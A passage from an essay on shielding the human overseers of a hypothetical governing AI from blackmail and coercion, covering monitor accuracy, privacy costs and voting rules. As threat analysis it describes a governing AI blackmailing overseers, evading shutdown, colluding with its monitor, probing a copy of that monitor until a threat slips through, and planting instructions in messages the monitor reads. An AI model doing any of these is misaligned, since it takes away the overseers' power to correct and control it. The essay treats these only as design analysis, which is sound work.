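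Models can also rely too much on familiar wording. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models that flagged mild, idiomatic swearing and passed harmful text that lacked the usual words of a threat. Both errors matter for the panel, because a monitor could flag an overseer's ordinary swearing and miss a politely worded blackmail threat.

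Different models can also give very different answers to the same question. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) gave four models 475 posts from an online relationship forum and asked whether each described abuse. They prepared four versions of every post, changing only the genders of the two people. In the version where both were women, OpenAI's model found abuse in 15% of posts and Llama 4 in 40%. Llama 4 also judged that 40% of the perpetrators in that version intended to exert power and control, but only 22% when the victim was a man and the perpetrator a woman. The study had no expert verdicts for comparison, so it can't show which model was most accurate. But the stories were otherwise identical, so at least some of the verdicts must have been wrong.

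An AI's response to signs of coercion can also vary with language. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote to seven AI systems in nine languages, posing as a woman whose partner wanted to track her location, and asked for help with a letter apologising for having refused. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five systems together refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one Chinese reply, DeepSeek V4 Flash criticised the partner's demand and then drafted a letter giving in to it. The study tested the systems' replies, not how well they detect coercion, but it suggests that the panel should test its monitor in every language the overseers speak at home.

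More context can either help or mislead a monitor. *Words Like Knives* (2025) tested how well models classify harmful messages between people who are close to each other. The models scored between 37.6 and 52.7 on a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Seeing the whole conversation improved their performance significantly, but background information about the relationship sometimes worsened it, perhaps because the models treated it as an excuse for the harmful message. A coercer who knew this could surround a threat with reasons to sympathise.

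Harmless text causes fewer problems, but small error rates add up over many messages. *PRISON* (2025) used a language model to look for criminal traits in text about everyday subjects such as diet and music. The model found them in 9 of 1,949 cases, or about 1 in 217. If a monitor made mistakes that often on single messages, an overseer who received 300 messages a week would have at least one wrongly flagged in about 75% of weeks. The monitor would therefore have to weigh several messages together before raising an alarm.

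The two 2025 studies used models that are now old, and newer ones probably do better. None of these studies tested blackmail of officials.

*Auditor in a box* argues that a wrongly flagged party will always have evidence that clears them, so designers can make the monitor oversensitive and let people appeal. That is plausible for a company flagged because its product shares a name with a public figure, but this approach works badly for coercion. An overseer may be able to show that a threatening text was a friend's joke, but can't prove that nobody made a threat in person. A coerced overseer would also have a strong reason to invent an innocent explanation.

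### Messages written for the monitor

Anyone who can write to an overseer can put text in front of the monitor. Someone who wanted to cast doubt on six overseers' votes could send each of them a convincing threat the day before the vote. A digital signature could show where each message came from, but not whether its author meant it. A coercer could also disguise a real threat by first sending friendly messages that made it look like a private joke.

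Language models also don't reliably separate the text they are examining from the instructions they should follow, so instructions written into a message may influence the monitor's verdict. This risk is greater if the monitor uses an openly available model, because an attacker can practise on an identical copy. But overseers have good reason to want an open model, because they can inspect it.

*Auditor in a box* suggests approving several models and choosing one at random for each check, so that a message is certain to work only if it can influence all of them. It also proposes that each party install its own secret filter in front of the model to look for attempts at manipulation. On the panel, such a filter would read private messages, and overseers couldn't inspect it. The post suggests letting the filter read the data but not change it, and limiting its output. Choosing a model at random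 looks like the safer precaution.

The prototype is a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no determined opponent has tried to break it.

### Reports that reveal too much

A monitor that could explain its alarms would be more useful than one that gave a fixed response, but explanations can reveal private details. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which small language models answered written questions about confidential documents inside an enclave. Without extra protection, questions designed to extract protected details succeeded in 49% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and the task. The enclave did not prevent this because the models revealed the details in their answers.

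Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model that checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed too much. In their experiments, the leak rate fell to 5% or less, which is a large improvement but not a proven limit. Even at a 1% leak rate, fifteen reports a week would produce about eight leaks a year.

The true rate may also be higher than the tests show. Duddu and He deliberately chose a filter model from a different company than the models it supervised, but they used another copy of the filter model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether paraphrased secrets had got through. The judge could therefore have missed the same paraphrases as the filter.

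Limiting the monitor to a few fixed answers avoids most of this risk. It could answer "no concern", "check on this person" or "unable to check properly". The last would cover missing records and signs of tampering, which "no concern" would otherwise hide. Ordinary code outside the model can block any other output. *Auditor in a box* is slightly stricter and limits each run to one bit, a yes or no.

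A small output can still be sensitive. "Is overseer 7 having an affair?" also has a yes-or-no answer, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person in a million. The panel therefore needs to specify the question as well as the form of the answer, and limit how often anyone can ask it.

ChatGPT already has a feature that reads private conversations and reports very little about them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can nominate someone to be notified if they appear to be at serious risk of harming themselves. If automated monitoring detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and then a small team reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short notice with the general reason but no chat details.

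Although the contact learns little, the reviewers who check the monitor's flags learn a lot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), on its checks for violent threats, says that people review flagged conversations because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group can't keep up with the disturbing material it has to review. Fifteen overseers would produce far less to review, but each reviewer would be another person who knew their secrets. Without reviewers, the panel would have to accept the monitor's mistakes.

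### When the question changes

*Auditor in a box* observes that the same monitoring software can search conversations for any subject, such as bioweapons or political opinions, and only the description of what to look for has to change.

Attestation can make that description harder to change secretly if the signed report covers the prompt, as it does in Duddu and He's system. The prototype in *Auditor in a box* requires both parties to sign the plan and rejects questions outside it.

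Changes made openly are harder to guard against because each one may be reasonable. OpenAI extended its safety alerts from teenagers' accounts to adults who opt in. It has also said that its methods for recognising risk across conversations, which now cover self-harm and violence, might later help with biology or cyber safety. A coercion monitor could similarly expand to cover bribery, then undisclosed meetings, then leaks to journalists.

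The monitor's scope can change even if the wording of its question stays the same. Prama and colleagues asked every model the same question, and Llama 4 found abuse more than twice as often as OpenAI's model. By switching models, the panel could double the number of overseers under suspicion, so a new model should need the same approval as a new question.

### The same model on both sides

If engineers built the monitor on the same model as the governing AI, the two would probably share blind spots. The monitor might mistake a veiled threat from the governing AI for tact. The governing AI could also test drafts of a threat on its own copy of the model until it found one that raised no alarm.

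The greater danger is that the monitor and the governing AI might share a goal. A monitor that favoured the governing AI could choose not to report its threats, or could raise false alarms about overseers who wanted to shut it down. Limiting the monitor to a fixed set of messages wouldn't prevent this, because a dishonest "check on this person" looks the same as an honest one.

Using a model from another developer reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Suppose two models each miss 20% of threats and either can raise an alarm. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of threats. If the second model misses 60% of the threats that the first one misses, both will miss 12%. Letting either model raise an alarm could also nearly double the number of false alarms compared with using one model.

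An older, weaker model could be a useful addition. It would miss more subtle threats, but it would also be less capable of sophisticated deception. If it detected an obvious threat and the stronger model reported nothing, that would be a reason to investigate the stronger model.

### Staged threats

The panel could check whether the monitor was still working by giving it staged cases. Airports test screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Each week, the program could insert an invented threat into a copy of each overseer's records inside the enclave. Nobody would have to receive a frightening message, and only the number of missed cases would leave the enclave.

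That would provide 780 tests a year. If the monitor caught every one, the panel could be 95% confident that its miss rate for threats of that kind was below 0.4%. The testers could also change one detail at a time, as Prama and colleagues did with gender, to see whether the monitor missed a threat when it was in another language or appeared to come from a friend.

Staged cases would reveal a monitor that had stopped working and let the panel compare models before replacing one. They would be much less useful for judging how well a monitor detects real coercion, because real coercers may use threats that the testers never thought of. The monitor might also recognise the staged cases as tests, just as the models in the blackmail experiments sometimes did, and perform better on them than on a real threat.

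## Would a monitored overseer still have a private life?

Even if no human sees the overseers' data, a well-tested monitor's reports could still reveal a lot about them, and neither hidden data nor limited reports would guarantee that overseers are free to live as they like. A secure enclave can keep people from seeing the data, at least until its hardware is breached, but even a yes-or-no answer from a sealed program can reveal a secret such as an affair.

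A monitor can also make an overseer less free without revealing anything. An overseer with a gambling problem might stop calling a counsellor for fear that the calls will set off an alarm. Nobody learns about the gambling, but the monitor has changed how the overseer lives. Trask and colleagues give an example in which the harm is deliberate. Somebody could train an algorithm on people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form, add mathematical privacy protection to its results, and still use those results to manipulate the same people.

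### What one alarm reveals

If Monday's report names overseer 7, colleagues will wonder whether overseer 7 has a secret. How much reason they have to wonder depends on the alarm's accuracy. For illustration, assume that 30% of overseers have a secret somebody could use against them, and that blackmail accounts for half of all coercion. The table shows the probability that a well-informed colleague should then assign to overseer 7 having such a secret.

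| Share of alarms that are right | After "check on this person" | After "possible blackmail" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 48% | 65% |
| 99% | 65% | 99% |

A more accurate detector is therefore worse for the privacy of the people it is meant to help. Vague wording protects them only up to a point.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time reveals almost nothing about an overseer's secrets, but it can still do harm. Colleagues may forget how often alarms are wrong. A false alarm can also expose private matters. For example, anyone who knows that the monitor reacts to signs of divorce may guess that the overseer is getting divorced.

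The timing of an alarm also helps colleagues guess what secret is being used against an overseer. If the alarm comes a week after newspapers report a data leak at a private clinic, they will suspect a medical secret. Sending every report at nine on Monday hides the hour of the threat but not the week. If checks took place only before quarterly votes, colleagues would have three months of possible events to consider.

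A lack of alarms also reveals something about an overseer's private life. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an overseer should expect about five false alarms in ten years of weekly checks. If these occurred at random, only about one overseer in 190 would have none. Ten years without an alarm would therefore suggest that the overseer has an unusually settled life or keeps important conversations away from the monitor.

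Coercers can also learn from silence. If each threat had an independent 90% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of four threats all going undetected would be 1 in 10,000. A coercer who sends four and sees nobody react can reasonably conclude that the monitor doesn't cover that channel, unless the panel is good at hiding its reactions.

### Why differential privacy can't hide an alarm

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result to limit how much it depends on any one person's data. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, state the exact condition for networks of contacts, but it has the same form for other data:

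Pr[result, given one version of a person's data] ≤ e^ε × Pr[same result, given any other version]

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. Kearns and colleagues call e^ε the "risk multiplier" because one person's data can multiply the chance of any bad outcome by at most that amount.

Now let the result be an alarm about overseer 7, and compare a week of records that contains a threat with a week that doesn't. The chance of an alarm is the detector's sensitivity in one case and its false-alarm rate in the other, so differential privacy requires that

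sensitivity ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

This caps the ratio that makes an alarm believable. For a weekly alarm to be right half the time, the ratio must reach 7,799, which requires an ε of about 9. Researchers often aim for an ε of 1 or less, which caps the ratio at 2.7.

The condition also applies when the detector stays silent, and the effect there is even worse. A detector that catches 90% of coerced overseers stays silent about the other 10%. At an ε of 1, it can stay silent about uncoerced overseers at most 2.7 times as often, or 27% of the time, so it must raise false alarms in at least 73% of checks on them. This conflict follows from the definition, so better mathematics won't remove it.

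Published totals would not work much better on such a small panel. The 195 checks in a quarter would produce about two false alarms, but a single overseer could account for as many as thirteen alarms. Hiding that person's whole contribution at an ε of 1 would therefore require adding noise that shifts the total by thirteen on average.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that equal protection for everyone is incompatible with finding particular people. Their alternative, meant for finding terrorists or people with an infectious disease, divides the population into protected and targeted people. It adds noise to the search so that nobody can learn much about a protected person's contacts, but it offers no privacy guarantee for targeted people. In tests on two large social networks, the method found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

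On the panel, the victims of coercion would be the targets with the weakest protection. The idea suits overseers' friends and relatives better. The monitor could treat them as protected, so an alarm would reveal little about any one of them. Even that would fail if the case for an alarm rested entirely on one message from the overseer's sister.

### Consent, context and control

The case for monitoring overseers begins with the fact that they take the job voluntarily and hold power that few other people have. By Pettit's standard, citizens are unfree if somebody can secretly steer the panel, even if nobody does, so they have a fair claim to some assurance about its members. Monitoring could also make overseers freer, because a blackmailer controls the victim for as long as the threat stays hidden.

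The overseers' consent is weaker than it looks, though. If refusing means losing the post, the panel will consist of people who don't mind being watched or are confident they can hide things. If monitoring is optional and fourteen overseers accept it, a fifteenth who refuses will soon face questions. And a serving overseer who dislikes a new version of the monitor may have to choose between accepting it and giving up a career.

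Overseers also can't consent for other people. If each of them exchanges messages with 200 people a week, a monitor that reads private messages will read those of up to 3,000 people who never agreed to be monitored. A friend who confides in an overseer about a miscarriage has agreed to tell only that overseer. Asking all these people for permission would be impractical, and an overseer's teenage son could hardly refuse. They would also gain little from giving up their privacy, since the monitor protects the overseer.

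The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why this seems wrong even if no human reads the messages. As Trask and colleagues summarise it, people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows according to the norms of the setting they shared it in. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of medical data, which is fine to share with a doctor but not with an insurer or employer.

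By this test, it is appropriate to tell the panel's security staff about a threat sent to an overseer's work address, because the threat concerns the panel's work. A therapist's bill belongs to health care, so if the monitor counts it towards an alarm, health information has reached the overseer's employer, even though the employer receives only the message "check on this person".

Nissenbaum allows new flows of information when they serve a setting's purposes better than the customary ones. A defender of the monitor could argue that overseers of a governing AI have no settled customs yet, and that protecting the panel from coercion justifies some departure from older customs. That seems right for information about threats but much less convincing for therapy bills, because therapy works only if patients speak freely.

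Non-domination is a harder standard to meet. Overseers whose monitor reports only threats still depend on the goodwill of anyone who could change what it reports. They would have reason to keep those people happy even if nobody ever made such a change.

### Clearance holders and nuclear crews

Millions of people already live under less intrusive monitoring. The US government used to reinvestigate people in sensitive posts every few years. Under continuous vetting, it now runs automated checks on their records and alerts security staff to possible problems. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reports that officials had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders.

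The system has since spread well beyond them. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), 78% of the people the government vets are enrolled. Officials plan to start enrolling people in low-risk posts in 2027 and to cover the whole vetted workforce by September 2028.

These checks do find things nobody had reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog, calculates that every hundred people enrolled produce about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter. At that rate, a panel of fifteen would produce about seven alerts in ten years, far more manageable than 78 false alarms. But record checks are suited to finding arrests and debts, so this is little evidence that they would find blackmail.

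Somebody also has to resolve the alerts. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves to new positions, so an alert can disadvantage people before anyone has decided whether it matters.

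The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which decides who is fit to work with nuclear weapons, relies more on human observers. A colonel said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* that everyone on a nuclear base takes part, from commanders and medical staff to a person's colleagues. The programme covered 12,000 airmen in 2012.

Outside reviewers found in 2014 that the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which monitors the fitness of people who work with nuclear weapons, was doing more harm than good. Units suspended people for a sprained ankle or a routine dental appointment off the base, largely to avoid criticism from inspectors. Some conscientious crew members skipped medical examinations they needed because they didn't want to let their teams down. Others declared themselves "stressed" to get out of unpleasant duties, which colleagues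 called "playing the card". Commanders thought that trouble with money, work or family was a much greater risk than medication, but the programme concentrated on medical records.

The Air Force's later version of the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) is meant to simplify decisions about who is reliable enough for nuclear weapons duty. A coercion monitor could go wrong in similar ways. Its operators would probably be criticized more for missing a threat than for raising a needless alarm, and an overseer who dreaded a difficult vote could learn to set off an alarm on purpose.

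### Afraid to ask for help

Monitoring can deter people from seeking help even when the risk to their careers is small. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most US government background investigations. Its *Fighting Mental Health Stigma* (2024) reports that 1,165 people with psychological concerns, alongside other concerns, were denied a clearance or lost one. None were denied or lost a clearance solely for seeking care. The Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* reports that these figures come from more than 7.7 million cases between 2013 and 2023, or about one case in 6,600. DCSA also warns that avoiding necessary care can raise security concerns.

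*Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*, a research review, reports that about 44% of military personnel still worry that leaders would treat them differently if they sought mental health care. Worry about their careers is the strongest predictor of reluctance to get treatment. The fear has some basis, since people who sought treatment were more likely to be discharged, although more serious illness could explain both the treatment and the discharge.

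Vana, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to Gambling Treatment Among American Military Personnel*, interviewed 28 veterans and serving personnel with gambling problems. Some had feared that if they asked for help they would be "flagged" and lose their clearance and their careers. The sample is too small to show how common this fear is. But a hidden gambling debt is the kind of secret a blackmailer looks for, and fear of the security system had given these people a reason to hide their gambling.

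Clearer rules would help somewhat. The US Energy Department's EAP Task Force (2007) found that employees hesitated to use counselling partly because they didn't know what they would have to report. But people can also become less open when they do understand the rules. *Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact* cites research in which service members were less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts after learning that their answers could lead to a referral. An honest panel should tell overseers exactly what sets off an alarm, but they would then also know what to hide from it.

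Confidential help seems to work better. In 2009 the US Army began testing confidential alcohol treatment, and soldiers used it, though the Army never expanded the scheme. The panel could offer counselling and legal advice that the monitor never sees. That would leave a gap in the monitoring, but an overseer who deals with a debt early gives a blackmailer less leverage.

### When the state punishes the secret

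Governments have also given blackmailers more leverage by punishing people for the secrets that blackmailers use. In 1953 a US executive order made "sexual perversion" a ground for dismissal from government service, and agencies used it to remove gay employees as security risks. In *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, a study for a Pentagon research centre, Sarbin (1991) counts more than 600 people dismissed this way in sixteen months, including staff of the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture.

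Other governments reasoned the same way. A Canadian police paper released by the LGBT Purge Fund (2025) quotes a 1956 British statement on "character defects" that might expose officials to blackmail by foreign agents.

John Vassall's case shows that the danger of blackmail was real, but the evidence was thin. The CIA admitted in one memo that it had few documented cases suitable for citing, though it maintained that foreign services had used blackmail for years. Sarbin examined 117 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1945. Six were gay, and he found that none of them had been a target of blackmail. One, Raymond DeChamplain, told investigators that Soviet agents had threatened to expose him, but Sarbin lists money as his main motive. These figures also leave out blackmail victims who were never caught.

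Sarbin argues that a blackmailer's power comes from the penalties that follow disclosure, including losing a job. By dismissing gay officials, the government therefore created part of the threat and gave victims a strong reason not to report blackmail.

A later Pentagon rule tried to remove the secret instead. According to *Security Clearances* (1995), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, gay applicants had to tell their family and colleagues about their orientation or risk losing a clearance. The rule took away the blackmailer's leverage, but only by making people expose themselves. A panel that demanded a full confession from every new overseer would do the same, and would also have to store the confessions.

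The auditors found no clearances denied or revoked over sexual orientation after 1991. Sarbin writes that people's vulnerability virtually disappears when they can safely disclose such a secret. The panel could apply this to affairs, debts and illnesses by promising that no overseer would lose their seat over them. It could not sensibly make the same promise about taking bribes, so a blackmailer with proof of a bribe would keep most of their leverage.

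## What should an alarm trigger?

Whoever receives an alarm usually has to decide what to do without knowing whether it is true. If each overseer has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm before a vote, at least one of the fifteen would do so before about one vote in seven (1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%). The panel therefore needs a response that does little damage when the alarm is false.

| Response | What a true alarm gains | What a false alarm costs | Would the coercer notice and retaliate? |
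|---|---|---|---|
| Private welfare check | The victim can get help before voting | An awkward conversation, and one more person who knows about the alarm | Not if every overseer has the same conversation |
| Delay of the vote | Time to find a hostage or trace a threat | A faulty AI keeps running | Yes, though a coercer who wants to block a correction may be pleased |
| Temporary suspension | One coerced vote disappears | An honest overseer loses a vote and perhaps a reputation | Yes, and may punish the victim for losing the vote |
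| Replacement by an alternate | The panel also stays at full strength | An honest overseer's vote passes to someone who may disagree | Yes, and may threaten the alternate next |
| Notice to the whole panel | Colleagues can look for other victims | Rumours about the overseer's private life | Yes, if the coercer is an overseer or is watching one |

The panel could have every overseer spend ten minutes alone with a counsellor before each vote, so that a coercer couldn't tell when an alarm had prompted a welfare check. The only effect of an alarm would be that the counsellor asks more carefully. With fifteen overseers and four votes a year, this would take sixty conversations a year.

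An English judge put a similar question to a whole jury. *R v Michael Morrison* (2009), a case summary from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, describes an attempt to intimidate jurors during a trial. The judge asked them to retire and consider whether they still felt free to decide on the evidence. The trial continued, and the appeal judges upheld the convictions. Asking the jurors together singled nobody out, but a frightened juror would have had to speak up in front of the others. Speaking up is easier in a private conversation, though a parent who believes that talking will get a child killed may still say that nothing is wrong.

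An alarm about one person can also cast doubt on the others. In a Northern Irish case published by the legal database BAILII, the judge responded to concerns about one juror by banning press reports and adjourning for a day while the police made enquiries. All the parties then asked the judge to discharge the other eleven jurors as well. Telling the whole oversight panel about an alarm could create similar pressure to remove its other members. A day's delay would do little harm if the vote concerned a routine correction, but in an emergency the delay might be all a coercer wanted.

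The US Energy Department has rules for suspending people who work with nuclear explosives and materials. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, a continuously updated online version of those rules, requires supervisors to immediately remove anyone they reasonably believe to be unreliable. Appearing to be "under unusual stress" can be a reason. The supervisor must tell a manager within 24 hours, and the worker must receive written notice within five business days. The rules describe removal as a precaution that does not in itself justify loss of pay, and a manager who reinstates the worker must explain why in writing.

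These rules are reasonable for a job that someone else can do in the meantime, but suspending an overseer can change the result of a vote.

### Six false alarms

Suppose someone sets off false alarms about six overseers, and the panel suspends them all. If suspended members still count toward the total, a correction still needs ten votes and cannot pass, because only nine overseers can vote.

The panel could instead require votes from two-thirds of its active members. Six of the remaining nine could then pass a correction, so a coercer would need six threats instead of ten to force one. The table gives the number of threats needed if none of the active overseers already agrees with the coercer.

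| Suspended | Active | Ten votes always required: to force / to block | Two-thirds of active members required: to force / to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 / 6 | 10 / 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 / 4 | 9 / 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 / 2 | 8 / 4 |
| 6 | 9 | Impossible / 0 | 6 / 4 |

An attacker who knows how overseers intend to vote may be able to change the result with false alarms, without threatening anyone. If nine favour a correction and six oppose it, the correction should fail. Under the two-thirds rule, false alarms about two opponents would let it pass by nine votes to four. With false alarms about six opponents, six overseers could pass a correction that the other nine opposed. Blocking a correction can be even easier. If exactly ten overseers support it, a false alarm about one of them defeats it under either rule.

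True alarms can have the same effect. Someone who wants to block a correction could send its supporters crude threats in the hope that the monitor detects them. Even if the supporters all ignore the threats, the panel's response to the alarm removes their votes.

Venezuela's National Assembly faced a dispute over whether suspended members count toward a two-thirds majority. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats, exactly enough for two-thirds, according to Fox News' *Venezuela's Supreme Court bars 4 lawmakers from taking seats*. After a legal challenge by supporters of the ruling party, the Supreme Court barred three opposition lawmakers and one socialist. That left the opposition with 109 seats, enough for two-thirds of the remaining 163 but not of the original 167. Havana Times' *Venezuelan National Assembly Abides by Supreme Court Ruling* reported that the opposition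 still had its two-thirds majority, while Latin Post's *Venezuelan Opposition Loses Supermajority* (2016) reported that the majority was lost.

The Assembly at first seated the three opposition lawmakers anyway, but gave in after the court declared the Assembly's decisions void until they were removed. In March 2017, the same court suspended the Assembly's constitutional powers, as the International Commission of Jurists' *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (2017) recounts. The court's power to decide who could vote gave it influence over what the Assembly could pass. Anyone who could trigger false alarms would have similar power over the panel if alarms led to automatic suspension.

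### Limits on suspension

The panel could allow no more than two suspensions at a time. Three or more false alarms would rarely occur by chance before the same vote, so reaching the limit would suggest an attack or some event that had upset several overseers at once. But suspending two opponents would be enough to pass the correction that nine overseers favoured and six opposed. Always requiring ten votes would prevent this, because suspending opponents wouldn't lower the number needed. Corrections would still be easy to block, which could help a governing AI avoid being shut down.

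Quick appeals would reduce the harm from accidental false alarms. With weekly checks and four-week suspensions, at least one overseer would be suspended about 45% of the time. If appeals took three days, that would fall to about 6%. Three days is still too long if the alarm comes the night before a vote. The vote could be postponed, but then an attacker could use alarms to delay votes.

Appeals also need a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. The nuclear programme resolves any doubt against the worker. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, a panel with that rule could exclude 99 honest overseers for every coerced one. A better rule would let a suspension lapse unless two officials agree to extend it, using evidence other than the alarm. Similarly, the nuclear programme requires two officials to approve drug and alcohol tests based on suspicion.

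Alternates keep the panel at full strength, but they can change its majority. Suppose a correction needs ten votes, and seven overseers support it while eight oppose it. An attacker triggers false alarms about six opponents, who are replaced by six alternates, each equally likely to vote either way. The correction now passes if at least three alternates support it, which happens about 66% of the time. With a limit of two suspensions, it could get at most nine votes and would fail. Alternates and a limit together therefore protect well against forced corrections, but less well against blocking. If a correction has exactly ten supporters, replacing one of them would still defeat it half the time.

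English law tries to make jury tampering pointless. In *J, S, M v R* (2010), the Court of Appeal warned that a trial judge may discharge a jury that someone has tampered with and decide the case alone. In another case before the court, a judge who was sure that tampering had taken place did both. A defendant who expects the judge to convict gains little by threatening jurors. The panel has no such substitute, because one coercer may want a shutdown and another may want to prevent it.

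The safest rule is probably that an alarm never changes who may vote. It could trigger a private check and, if the vote can wait a day, an in-person secret paper ballot for the whole panel. A false alarm would then require everyone to go to the meeting room. An overseer who wanted to step aside could still ask for an alternate and give illness as the reason. This would leave some coerced votes in the count, especially from parents whose child is being held hostage, but automatic suspension would make it much easier for an attacker to remove honest votes.

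### Sharing control

Some protective measures, such as the US military's two-person rule, don't require monitoring anyone. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorized action. Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018) quotes an account of the Titan II missile, whose launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once.

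The requirement that both people understand the task would matter for the panel too, because a colleague who can't tell a harmful instruction to the governing AI from a routine one is a poor safeguard. The two-person rule doesn't cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the president makes alone, so it would do nothing about a coerced president. The panel, by contrast, divides the highest decision among fifteen people.

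The internet's root key comes closer to the panel's arrangement. It anchors the digital signatures that let computers check that the addresses they receive for website names are genuine. IANA manages the key, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the equipment that holds it. Recovering the key that protects its backup takes five of seven other people. All of these people must come from separate organisations outside the bodies that run the root. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers at each of two sites, with no two at the same site from the same country. A coercer would have to threaten people in three countries to gain the officers' part of the access at one site.

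The pandemic showed how an emergency can weaken shared control. Four representatives who couldn't travel arranged to send their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles (Davies, *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). The stand-ins were staff of ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees the root (*Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19*, ICANN, 2020). The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. The Register (2020) reports that staff had considered drilling open the deposit boxes that held the officers' cards.

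ICANN announced the change and streamed the ceremony online, and letting the signatures expire would have been worse. But the credentials had passed from independent outsiders to one organisation's employees. A governing AI that could create an emergency, or merely declare one, might exploit a similar exception. The panel should therefore decide in advance who may act for absent overseers and for how long.

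### Time, turnover and distance

A waiting period forces a coercer to keep control for longer. Suppose a correction needs a second vote two weeks after the first, and the police have a 10% chance of finding a hostage on any given day. They would find the hostage before the second vote about 77% of the time. The DNS root key has a much longer waiting period. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a replacement key appeared publicly in January 2025 and was expected to take over signing from the older key on 11 October 2026.

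An emergency shutdown can't wait two weeks. Even the root key's emergency ceremonies would take place about 48 to 72 hours after an announcement, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. The panel could let any five overseers pause the AI for three days while a permanent decision went through the normal process. But someone could then force a pause by threatening five overseers, which could be serious if the AI runs the power grid. The panel would therefore have to limit repeated pauses.

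Rotation limits how long a coercer can use a secret, but it also gives coercers new people to investigate. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* makes root-key officers eligible for compulsory retirement after five years. It limits length-of-service replacements to one officer per regular ceremony, so that experience isn't lost all at once. One current officer has served since 2010, which suggests the panel would need fixed terms for reliable turnover.

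Choosing overseers by lot makes it harder for a coercer to know whom to threaten. Suppose officials draw fifteen overseers from a trained pool of 150 the day before each vote. A coercer who wanted an even chance of controlling six of them, enough to block any correction, would have to control about 55 people in the pool, compared with six on a fixed panel. But the pool would need training, its members would have less experience than permanent overseers, and someone could rig the draw.

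Criminals also threaten jurors, whom courts choose by lot. In *Twelve good men true– safe*, the barristers Wolchover and Heaton-Armstrong discuss a robbery case in which the last of three trials collapsed after alleged jury tampering. They propose hiding jurors' names and faces instead of giving them police protection. Jurors would identify themselves with a swipe card and PIN, and a bus with tinted windows would bring them to court from a secret meeting point. Even then, they worry about corrupt court staff and lawyers' clerks. Anonymity would suit overseers less well, because the public has a stronger claim to know who can switch off the government's AI, and an AI that ran the payroll would have the overseers' names anyway.

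A single government can less easily arrest or threaten all the members together if they live in several countries, though it can still detain relatives within its reach. A country may also be unwilling to give foreigners a vote on how its own AI governs.

Protecting families is expensive but well understood. Hansard (1983), the record of Britain's parliament, reports that 78 police officers guarded one jury around the clock after a juror reported an approach. In the robbery case, one proposed protection plan would have cost about £6 million for a six-month trial. At the same cost per person, guarding fifteen overseers would cost about £15 million a year, not counting their relatives. A government could afford that, but guards intrude on private life too. The Court of Appeal said that a constant police presence at jurors' homes might be unreasonable, and an overseer might have to live with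 one for years. Guards also can't stop a blackmailer who already has compromising photographs.

### When one coercer can reach everyone

Larger panels help most when coercions are independent, so that a threat to one overseer doesn't make threats to the others more likely. Suppose each overseer has a 10% chance of being under coercion at the time of a vote. This is far higher than the one coerced week in ten years assumed earlier, but it makes the effect easier to see. The chance that at least six of fifteen are under coercion is

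C(15,6) × 0.1^6 × 0.9^9 + … + 0.1^15 ≈ 0.0022,

or about 1 in 440. On a panel of thirty, where blocking a correction takes eleven votes, the chance falls to about 1 in 11,000.

It is plausible that overseers are coerced independently of one another if the threats come from unrelated criminals with different victims and motives. Independence fails if one state buys a stolen medical database that covers half the panel, or if the governing AI holds everyone's records. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one coercer threatens the whole panel, and that each overseer then gives in half the time. Otherwise, each overseer separately has a 9.2% chance of being under coercion, which keeps the overall risk per person at 10%. The last row adds a monitor that detects 20% of coerced overseers and assumes, generously, that every true alarm frees the victim.

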